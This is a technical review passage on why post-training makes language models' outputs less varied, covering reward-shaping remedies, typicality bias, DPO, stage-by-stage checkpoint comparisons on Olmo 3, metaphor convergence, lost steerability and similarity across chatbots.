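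GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by changing the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor. Every other good answer y gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β · log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y)). Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards. At a β of 0.1, a good answer one tenth as likely as the anchor gets a bonus of about 0.23. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus exactly offsets the answer's lower reference probability, so all good answers end up equally likely.

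In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to output either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs converged on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often.

Results on open-ended questions were less clear. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations, using a reward model to score its answers. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms that score each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. They measured quality with a second reward model that was not used in training.

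| Model | Quality score | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct kinds have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse KL version of MARA is not clearly better than GRPO on that measure. The forward KL version leads more convincingly and has the best quality score. Neither version restored the variety in meaning, as measured by embeddings, that the model had before training. The ordinary algorithms hardly reduced the number of distinct kinds, so this is a weak test of whether MARA can counter collapse.

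When the researchers applied MARA to a generator of candidate drug molecules, the generator found about 4 percent more high-scoring molecules on one task (6,834 against 6,569), but the number of broadly different structures fell from 67 to 59. A similar problem could arise with text. If every good text were equally probable, an idea that can be phrased in a thousand ways would get far more of the total probability than one that can be phrased in ten. MARA also depends on a reliable threshold, because if the reward model wrongly scores a strange answer above it, MARA gives that answer a larger bonus for being strange.

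The target distribution is the product of the reference model and a reward term, so a developer can also flatten it by changing the reference. *SAGE* does this by reshaping the reference to favour less common lines of reasoning wherever several seem plausible. It keeps the KL penalty because a model trained without one can exploit flaws in the reward.

### Whether expected reward causes collapse by itself

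The formula for the optimum does not fully explain the test with the numbers 1 and 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so their odds should have stayed the same as in the reference model. Instead, nearly every ordinary run settled on one number, and in some runs it was apparently the one the reference model made less likely. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds.

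They analyse a simplified learner with one adjustable score per outcome and no KL penalty. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the learner's current average reward. Under ordinary gradient training, the logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a its advantage. A common good answer turns up more often in the samples, so it gets more reinforcement than a rare one with the same reward.

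Suppose a learner gives correct answer A 30 percent of the time, correct answer B 10 percent, and a wrong answer 60 percent. A starts out three times as likely as B. Under the equation, A becomes about 8 times as likely as B by the time 90 percent of the answers are correct, and about 24 times as likely at 99 percent. The reward doesn't favour A over B, since any mixture of the two would earn the maximum. The narrowing comes from the way gradient training increases the reward.

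Sinha and colleagues claim more than their equation supports. They call collapse unavoidable even with equal rewards, but if every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the odds do not drift. They also say the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but a KL penalty in the objective adds terms to it, and the optimum then keeps the reference odds of 3 to 1. A weak penalty may still act too slowly to have much effect in a run of ordinary length, which would reconcile the two analyses and fit the results with 1 and 2.

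The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the fraction of the current group of samples that have the same outcome. In a group of 16 correct answers where A appears 12 times and B 4 times, each A receives a reward of 1.33 and each B receives 4. In the simplified learner, this makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its original reward, so A and B become equally likely.

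The researchers added the scaling to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. The score is the share of those answers that appear in the model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

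These are large gains. The 43.9 percent for causal graphs is the best result from fifteen reported combinations of settings, but even the worst (17.6 percent) beat plain GRPO.

Scaling rewards this way requires recognizing when two outputs count as the same outcome. A program can check this for causal graphs. But sixteen stories would all differ in wording, so each would have a frequency of one in sixteen. Every reward would then grow by the same factor, and the correction would have no effect. A developer would need a reliable way to sort stories into kinds before using the method on creative writing.

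### Preference collapse

Human preferences often have no single right answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that standard RLHF generally fails to reflect the split among raters, even when the reward model represents their preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, a 51 to 49 preference produces a model that always gives the majority's answer. With a KL penalty and a β of 1, the tuned model's odds of giving one answer over the other are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's.

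Suppose the reference model recommends coffee 90 percent of the time and tea 10 percent. If raters are evenly split, the tuned model still recommends coffee 90 percent of the time. Even if 60 percent of raters prefer tea, it recommends coffee 86 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the reference model gives one answer nearly all the probability and the minority's preference virtually disappears. Replacing KL with other f-divergences, the family of measures it belongs to, does not remove the bias, because the solution still depends on the reference model.

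To see how common the extreme case is, they generated pairs of answers to the same prompts with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more moderate. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token lowers the probability of a text. This also limits what we can infer about opinions from the measurement. A long reply recommending tea may be far less likely than a short one recommending coffee, but there are many ways to recommend tea, and together they may be quite probable.

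Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the target proportional to exp(R) and removes the reference model. The pure form failed badly on OPT-1.3B, where perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Without the reference model, little kept the output close to natural language. A revised version applies the entropy bonus only to answers that are sufficiently probable under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. On the researchers' measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences, this version scored 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, compared with 2.23 and 1.16 for standard RLHF. The measure compares pairs of exact texts, so the difficulty with length applies here too.

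### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the rewards themselves favour conventional answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, they will prefer the more typical of two equally good answers, and the reward model will learn the same preference.

Zhang and colleagues model the reward as the answer's true quality plus α · log π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias and the reference model's probability stands in for typicality. When this reward is put into the formula for the optimum, the extra term combines with the reference probability. Among answers of equal true quality, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to

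π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

With no bias (α = 0), the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep the same relative odds as in the reference model. Any positive α raises the exponent and sharpens the distribution. Suppose a reference model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.5, a β of 0.5 gives an exponent of 2, and a β of 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.

| | Reference | Exponent 2 | Exponent 6 |
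|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 50% | 66% | 95% |
| Second joke | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Third joke | 20% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Effective number | 2.80 | 2.35 | 1.23 |

Collecting more ratings would not help correct the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the bias is part of what the raters prefer.

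Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters favor typical text using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α, which measures the strength of this tendency, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

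They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used five base models to compare the likelihood of the two answers in each pair. The more likely answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. However, these pairs were not matched for quality, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

### From the HelpSteer estimate to a sharpened model

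A positive α in the HelpSteer data alone does not show how much typicality bias narrows a trained model, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token. Ignoring this difference and using an α of 0.57 with a β of 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7, which would leave the most common of the three jokes with about 97 percent of the probability.

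If raters respond to average predictability per token, the bias must be divided by the answer's length, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βL) for answers of equal length L. For jokes of 20 tokens, the exponent is about 1.3, and the three jokes get probabilities of roughly 55, 28 and 17 percent. For answers of 200 tokens, it is 1.03, which is barely any sharpening. A much lower β, such as 0.001, would raise the exponent for 200-token answers to nearly 4. The same measured bias could therefore produce severe narrowing or almost none, depending on β and the length of the answers.

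Answers matched for correctness can still differ in clarity, organization or completeness. Clear, fluent writing is likely to score well with a base model and is also more helpful, so some of the estimated α may be a reasonable preference for better writing. Separating this from a preference for conventional text would require pairs that independent judges consider equally good but that differ in how conventional they are. It would also help to use jokes and stories, since HelpSteer's ratings of correctness and helpfulness are a poor guide to what people want from fiction.

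A smaller gap is that Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, while the reference model in the KL penalty has often already been through supervised fine-tuning. The two terms combine into a single exponent only if both use the same model. The evidence makes typicality bias a credible contributor to mode collapse, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### How DPO inherits the objective

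DPO trains on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the solution above, rearranged to express the reward in terms of the two models:

R(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the terms containing Z cancel. The remaining terms can go directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the generator so that the formula gives the raters' choices high probability. With unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. Small reward gaps therefore again become large odds, while equally preferred answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. Any typicality bias in the ratings sharpens the output distribution.

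Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair. If a hundred raters judged the same two answers and split 55 to 45, DPO's training loss would be lowest at the odds given by the formula, about 7 times the reference odds at a β of 0.1. If only one rater judged them, increasing the odds would keep lowering the loss, however large the odds became, because the data would show no disagreement. Reward models are trained on the same limited judgements, but once a reward model's scores are fixed, the KL penalty keeps the odds finite.

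DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF repeatedly samples new answers from the model during training and scores them. DPO's loss depends only on how the odds between the two answers in each pair change, so both can become less likely while probability moves to texts that no rater has seen. Xiao and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO performed worse than training with a reward model, and mention the mismatch between the fixed answers and the model's own as a possible reason. So the formula DPO shares with RLHF is a less reliable guide to the variety of a DPO-trained model's output, which has to be measured directly.

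## Which stage of post-training makes text models less varied

In theory, preference training should reduce variety somewhat, but a finished chatbot has also gone through SFT and often further reinforcement learning. To find out which stages reduce variety, researchers have to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved after each stage. For years most companies released only the finished model, so outsiders usually could not make this comparison.

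The best-known guess wrongly blamed RLHF. It came from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a pseudonymous researcher called janus about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to developers. The model gave nearly the same answer each time to an open question and strongly favoured particular values when asked for a random number. OpenAI had instead trained it by SFT, on answers that people had written and on model outputs that raters had scored highly. In a 2023 post, the AI safety company Conjecture reported that similar tests on text-davinci-003, a successor that had been through RLHF, did not reproduce the effect.

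Text-davinci-002 became very repetitive without any reinforcement learning. Human preferences may still have contributed, because OpenAI used raters' judgments to choose which outputs the model should imitate.

Controlled comparisons followed. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after SFT with models that had gone on to RLHF. RLHF made summaries more alike in wording and meaning, both for the same text and across different texts. The same study found no meaningful difference in variety on a second task, following general instructions, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) attributed the loss of variety on creative tasks to the reward-based stage. Other researchers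 attributed the similarity of stories to DPO and the similarity of mathematical solutions to SFT.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked base models and their aligned versions for random numbers, poems, and moves in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. The base models were less predictable, while the aligned ones tended to favour certain answers, such as the number 7. The comparison spans the whole of post-training, so it does not show which stage reduced variety.

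In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) came closer to isolating a stage by comparing instruction-trained models with versions that had also had preference training. They used each model to simulate populations of people, asked for judgements such as which colour goes with a word, and compared the variation within each simulated person with the variation across the population. No model matched the diversity of real people, and the preference-trained versions were generally less diverse than those with only instruction training.

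### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues made the fullest comparison of stages so far, using 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its developers trained one base model in three separate ways and published the checkpoint after every stage. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different rewards or lengths of training.

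The researchers sampled 16 answers to every prompt from each checkpoint, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic and programming to summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. For the Think line, they removed the written reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning (mean pairwise embedding distance) at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

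| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of the Think line's loss of variety happens during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow source of its example answers, which came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model that imitates two similar teachers will learn the small range of answers they give, which leaves little variety for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that DPO has little effect because both answers in a preference pair are already close to the model's most likely answer, so the difference between them is small and gives only a weak training signal.

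The developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after its SFT, when the model had already lost 62 percent of its variety. They then trained it on 2.2 million answers without reasoning, drawn from several sources. This second round of SFT restored about two fifths of the lost variety, bringing the loss down to 38 percent. That figure therefore does not measure what SFT does to a base model, although the Instruct line seems to show a milder SFT followed by a harsher DPO.

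That recovery was uneven. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the average distance between answers rose from 0.12 to 0.33, close to the base model's 0.35. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, it fell from 0.16 to 0.13. DPO's large average effect across the 15 tasks comes mostly from news summaries, TruthfulQA and a test of predicting a program's output. On stories, real user requests and conversations about values, the Instruct line had already lost 49 to 65 percent of the base model's variety by the end of SFT, and DPO removed only another 2 to 11 percent. In both lines, most of the loss in open-ended writing had happened by the end of SFT.

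This is clearest in stories, because the base model's stories were its most varied outputs. The Vendi scores below are out of 16, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged quality.

| Checkpoint | Vendi score for stories | Preferred to the base model's story |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | |
| Think, after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
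| Instruct, after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six variants | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49 to 55% |

Most of the improvement in quality comes at the same stage as most of the loss of variety. The base model was never trained to answer requests, so some of its variety, though nobody has measured how much, may come from texts that stray from the prompt or never become stories.

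RL-Zero keeps nearly all the variety because training hardly changes the model, but for the same reason it also keeps most of the base model's faults. Its variants solved between 50 and 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the finished Think model. Their stories were no better than the base model's, which is unsurprising, since nothing in their training rewarded good stories.

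One variant, trained for longer on programming, did improve a great deal, solving 67 percent of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt. Its programs overall were as varied as the base model's. Among correct programs, the average distance was smaller, at 0.07 against 0.12 for the base model, but a comparison of program structure showed almost no difference between the two models. These results are weak evidence either way on whether reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without making its output less varied.

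### Reasoning and the answer format

The Think and Instruct lines also differ in format, since only the Think models reason before answering. To test whether the reasoning causes the loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip it by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer. They report that this recovered no variety on any task and conclude that the loss is in the models' weights.

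The claim that switching off the reasoning changes nothing is too broad. Their detailed results support it for most tasks but not for summaries. When the finished Think model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, the average distance between its summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For news summaries the distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22, while for stories it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. The extra variety in the summaries may consist largely of bad ones, because their quality fell sharply. GPT-4.1 mini preferred 98 percent of the news summaries to the reference summaries when the model used reasoning, but only 50 percent when it didn't.

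The low sampling temperature is a less serious worry, since it cut the base model's variety by only about 11 percent.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Some of the variety is lost simply because wrong answers are removed. Karouzos and colleagues separate this from real narrowing by also measuring variety among only the correct answers, on six tasks where a program can check them.

On GSM8K, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the finished Think model. Between correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. By these figures, about 70 percent of the fall comes from correct answers becoming more alike. Karouzos and colleagues put the share at 57 to 64 percent for mathematics as a whole.

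A weakness of the split is that the distance among correct answers can only be computed for problems where a model got at least two of its 16 attempts right. The base model does so on fewer problems, presumably easier ones, so the two models are compared on partly different problems. This matters little for GSM8K, where every model solves about 95 percent of the problems within 16 attempts, but it could matter a lot for HumanEval, where the base model rarely succeeds.

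Even in mathematics, narrowing the range of correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, means sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. It raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had less room to improve, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so voting among them added little information. On TruthfulQA, voting made almost every model slightly worse, since the most frequent answer was often the misconception that the question was meant to test.

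The split is impossible for stories and questions of value, where variety is most worth having. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the finished Think model had lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. An embedding distance cannot show which opinions went missing, or whether any did. The Think model's answers to these prompts still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but that could mean either a range of views or inconsistency.

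### Convergence that a prompt can reveal in a base model

If SFT causes most of the loss of variety in open-ended writing, it might do so by teaching the model new habits or by bringing out existing ones. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the habits are already in the base model.

The researchers took 100 open-ended questions that chatbots were known to answer repetitively, and sampled 50 answers to each from two model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The table gives the average cosine similarity between answers to the same question, so higher numbers mean less variety.

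| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is largely in place after SFT. Nearly the same questions drew the most uniform answers at that stage as at the end of post-training. But the comparison leaves out the base models, because they answer only when given special prompts, and a similarity of 0.7 is hard to interpret without that baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found median similarities of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. If the two studies' measurements are comparable, the smaller Tülu model may have been reasonably varied after SFT. DPO then cut the average distance between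 its answers by about a third, from 0.29 to 0.20, so preference training had more than a minor effect in that family.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 dealt with the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models usually choose for them. The model still developed clear favourites, most often calling time a river, nostalgia a photograph and doubt a shadow. On average, the favourite image appeared in 39 of the 100 metaphors on each topic.

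Fortier and colleagues next added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's average share rose from 39 to 69 percent. When it used food instead, such as time as a sandwich or hope as ice cream eaten alone after a breakup, the model did not adopt the new image, and the original one kept an average share of 32 percent. They conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

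Their own follow-up weakens that conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times among the roughly 1,000 training examples. They regard even one example as a strong intervention, since chatbots converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. That argument is reasonable for particular phrases but weaker for broad habits of style and structure, which millions of examples from one or two teachers could repeat far more than seven times.

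Finally, they tested base models without further training, using three kinds of prompt. A plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time") produced a wide range of images, including rubber bands and worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, which imitates the start of a chatbot's reply, most of the variety disappeared. Time was then a river in 87 percent of Llama 3.1's metaphors, and a thief in 85 percent of Olmo 3's and 76 percent of Qwen3's. Metaphors for other topics converged less. The most common image for hope made up at most 34 percent of any model's metaphors.

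A base model's output depends on what kinds of document the text so far could belong to. A line about time might come from a poem, a school exercise, a song or a chatbot's reply, and the model's predictions mix what would follow in each. If the text includes a cheerful offer of help, the model continues it as a chatbot's reply, with conventional metaphors. SFT makes the same shift permanent. On this account, a base model imitating an assistant can still write in other ways, and the context only determines which one it uses.

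The examples in a prompt can steer this choice in either direction. When three well-known metaphors preceded the request, Llama 3.1 answered with a river 82 percent of the time. With three less conventional metaphors, it did so 27 percent of the time, and most of the remaining answers were spread over 26 other images. The most common answers also changed between training stages, so a base model seems able to converge on any of several answers, depending on the prompt or the training data.

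The chat template, which models see throughout post-training, may play a similar part. It is the set of markers that software places around each message to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun, An and colleagues varied the template on tasks such as completing a story. Full templates gave the most uniform outputs and minimal formatting gave the most varied, and raising the temperature did not undo the effect. The models they tested, unlike base models, had already learned to associate the markers with a particular way of answering, so the result shows that the format triggers the narrow behaviour but not where that behaviour came from.

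The metaphor experiments also do not establish that the convergence comes from ordinary human writing, because Fortier and colleagues did not examine the base models' training data. They suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data may have contained more chatbot-like text. If so, some of the convergence that looks innate in recent base models could have been learned from the output of aligned models. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before 2022 would help settle this.

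### Fine-tuned models that are too varied

All these studies treat the base model as the standard, but a developer may want a model to be as varied as a particular group of people. A model can also be too varied by that standard, a fault called over-dispersion. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures both faults with one number, the probability that two independent answers to the same question match.

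Suppose 60 percent of a group answer yes to a survey question and 40 percent answer no. Two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Two answers from a model that answers yes 90 percent of the time agree with probability 0.82. The ratio of the model's probability to the group's is 1.58. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

The researchers computed this ratio for four small instruction-trained models, using three large opinion surveys. They told each model which demographic group to answer for and recorded the probability it gave to each option. Three models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1 from the start. For programming problems, they compared the structures of whole programs. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers and both Gemma models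 were less varied, with medians from 0.74 to 1.64.

They then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. On the programming problems, fine-tuning reduced variety in the models that had too much and increased it in those that had too little. Fewer examples could do harm. Qwen3.5-2B, which had needed no correction, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

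Small samples do harm because random errors in either direction make a model look too uniform. Suppose the true split is even, and two training runs on small samples produce models that answer yes 70 and 30 percent of the time. Their average is right, but two answers from the same model match with probability 0.58, when the true figure is 0.5. A model that starts out too evenly spread has an error in the opposite direction, and whether the result is too uniform or too varied depends on which error is larger.

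With enough data both errors shrink. If p is the human distribution and q the model's, and C is the probability that two answers match, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees that the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. That is useful for a survey question with a few options but of little help for stories. If two human stories share a basic idea one time in a hundred, a difference of 0.1 would allow the model's stories to do so eleven times as often. Moreover, no one can bring a model's distribution over whole stories anywhere near that close to the human one.

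The guarantee also applies only to training that imitates the population's answers, not to preference training, which targets a different distribution.

### Whether these findings conflict

Karouzos and colleagues hold that the training data determine at which stage variety is lost, Fortier and colleagues hold that the base model was already convergent, and the survey experiments indicate that SFT need not narrow a model at all. These claims are compatible as descriptions of what happens, because SFT has two effects. It fixes the model in the role of an assistant, which brings out whatever conventional answers the base model associates with that role. Where the training data contain many answers to similar requests, it also pulls the model towards the spread of those answers. That spread is wide when the answers come from thousands of survey respondents and narrow when they come from two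 teacher models, partly because the teachers' own developers had already put them through post-training. A training set of 30 metaphors on other topics contains no answers about time or hope, so on those topics the model follows the base model's habits.

To preserve variety, Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw example answers from many models, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse data would solve the problem. The Olmo results give some support to this doubt, because the Instruct line had the broader data and still finished with 34 percent of the base model's variety, slightly less than the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that broader data may delay the loss of variety without raising the final level.

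No experiment has yet isolated the effect of the number of teachers on variety. Comparing the two Olmo lines cannot isolate it because they differ in their teachers, answer format, preference pairs and starting points. A fair test would train one base model several times on the same prompts and the same number of answers, changing only how many sources the answers came from, and would include one set of answers written by people. It would also need more than one size of model, since all 13 Olmo checkpoints had 7 billion parameters. These experiments did not address the separate question of how safety data in the mixture affects variety.

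### Collapsed defaults and lost steerability

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else, such as a happy ending from a model that otherwise always writes sad ones. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training that narrows the default also damages a model's ability to meet such requests, which they call steerability.

The study used questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group, lead to different but reasonable choices. For each of six pairs of values, it trained one copy of a model to favour one side and another copy to favour the other, making 12 runs per model. It used SFT with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO with GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF with Llama 3.1. All the training questions were multiple choice, and all questions about work and family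 were reserved for testing.

At each checkpoint, the researchers first asked questions neutrally to find the model's default. They then told it to answer according to one of two values, and separately according to the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

Early in the first pass through the SFT data, the models already chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family. Steerability was high for both sides at first but declined as training went on. When steering failed, the models gave the trained answer whichever value the instruction named. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and both effects were worse when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline came later in free writing, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

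A model that fails to follow an instruction might be unable to identify which answer fits the instruction, or might be able to identify it and still not comply. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given value, without asking them to adopt that value. The models' ability to do this declined at about the same rate as their steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, the model could no longer identify the right answer either.

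They then briefly trained the final Llama 3.1 models, which had scored near zero on both tests, on the identification questions alone. The models' scores on new questions rose to over 90 percent on both tests, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The two kinds of prompt were worded almost identically, so part of the recovery may be simple transfer from one task to the other. Still, so little training could hardly have taught the models six pairs of values from scratch. The knowledge was probably still in the weights, but ordinary instructions no longer drew it out.

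The training in these experiments was far more one-sided than that of any commercial chatbot, because every example for a given value favoured the same side. Dierking and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect, and their results do not show how much steerability released models have lost. They do show that measurements of default answers, which nearly all the studies of variety report, can miss a loss of steerability. Two models with equally narrow defaults may differ completely in what they can still write when asked.

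## How alike different chatbots' answers are, and what this does to people's work

A user who finds one chatbot's story dull may gain little by asking another chatbot if separately built models favour the same ideas. In that case, people who use different chatbots may still produce similar work. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models do favour similar ideas. Experiments on people who write with chatbots also find a loss of variety, but most cannot show that alignment causes it.

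### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. More than half of the queries asked for creative writing, and 15 percent asked for ideas. They chose 100 of the queries, sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and described 25 of the models in detail. They used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which did little to narrow the output.

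The average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Across pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, though that is less surprising from models of the same family.

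Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query, picked out the 50 most alike, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues, who re-examined the study in 2026, calculated that the 50 would come from about 22 models if nothing in an answer depended on which model wrote it. The observed average is closer to 1 than to 22, but nobody knows what 25 independent human writers would score.

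### How much of the similarity comes from the shared prompt

Jiang and colleagues used answers to different queries as their baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter one, answers to the same query that express different ideas, and found a median similarity of about 0.7. So two models with an average similarity of 0.71 may well be expressing different ideas most of the time. This is less likely when the average is 0.82.

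Some convergence remains under the stricter baseline. In one of Jiang and colleagues' runs, with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of pairs of answers to the same query scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate among answers with different ideas. The stricter baseline may be slightly too strict, because it also consists of models' answers and so includes any style chatbots share that makes their different ideas look alike. Across unrelated queries, style makes almost no difference, since two answers from one model score 0.111 on average and two from different models score 0.109. Style could matter more within a single topic.

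The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues originally described the answers as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors and found the river in 80.5 percent of them, along with many rare images. They also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study.

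| Image in the original study's answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 90.2% |
| Thief | 4.5% |
| Weaving | 3.3% |

The full list contained 144 images, or 78 without one model that had answered with long lists of suggestions. There was no sizable second cluster, but this correction hardly makes the models look more varied, because one image appearing in nine out of ten answers shows less variety than two images appearing about equally often. The example does exaggerate the general problem, because answers about time varied less within each model than answers on any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

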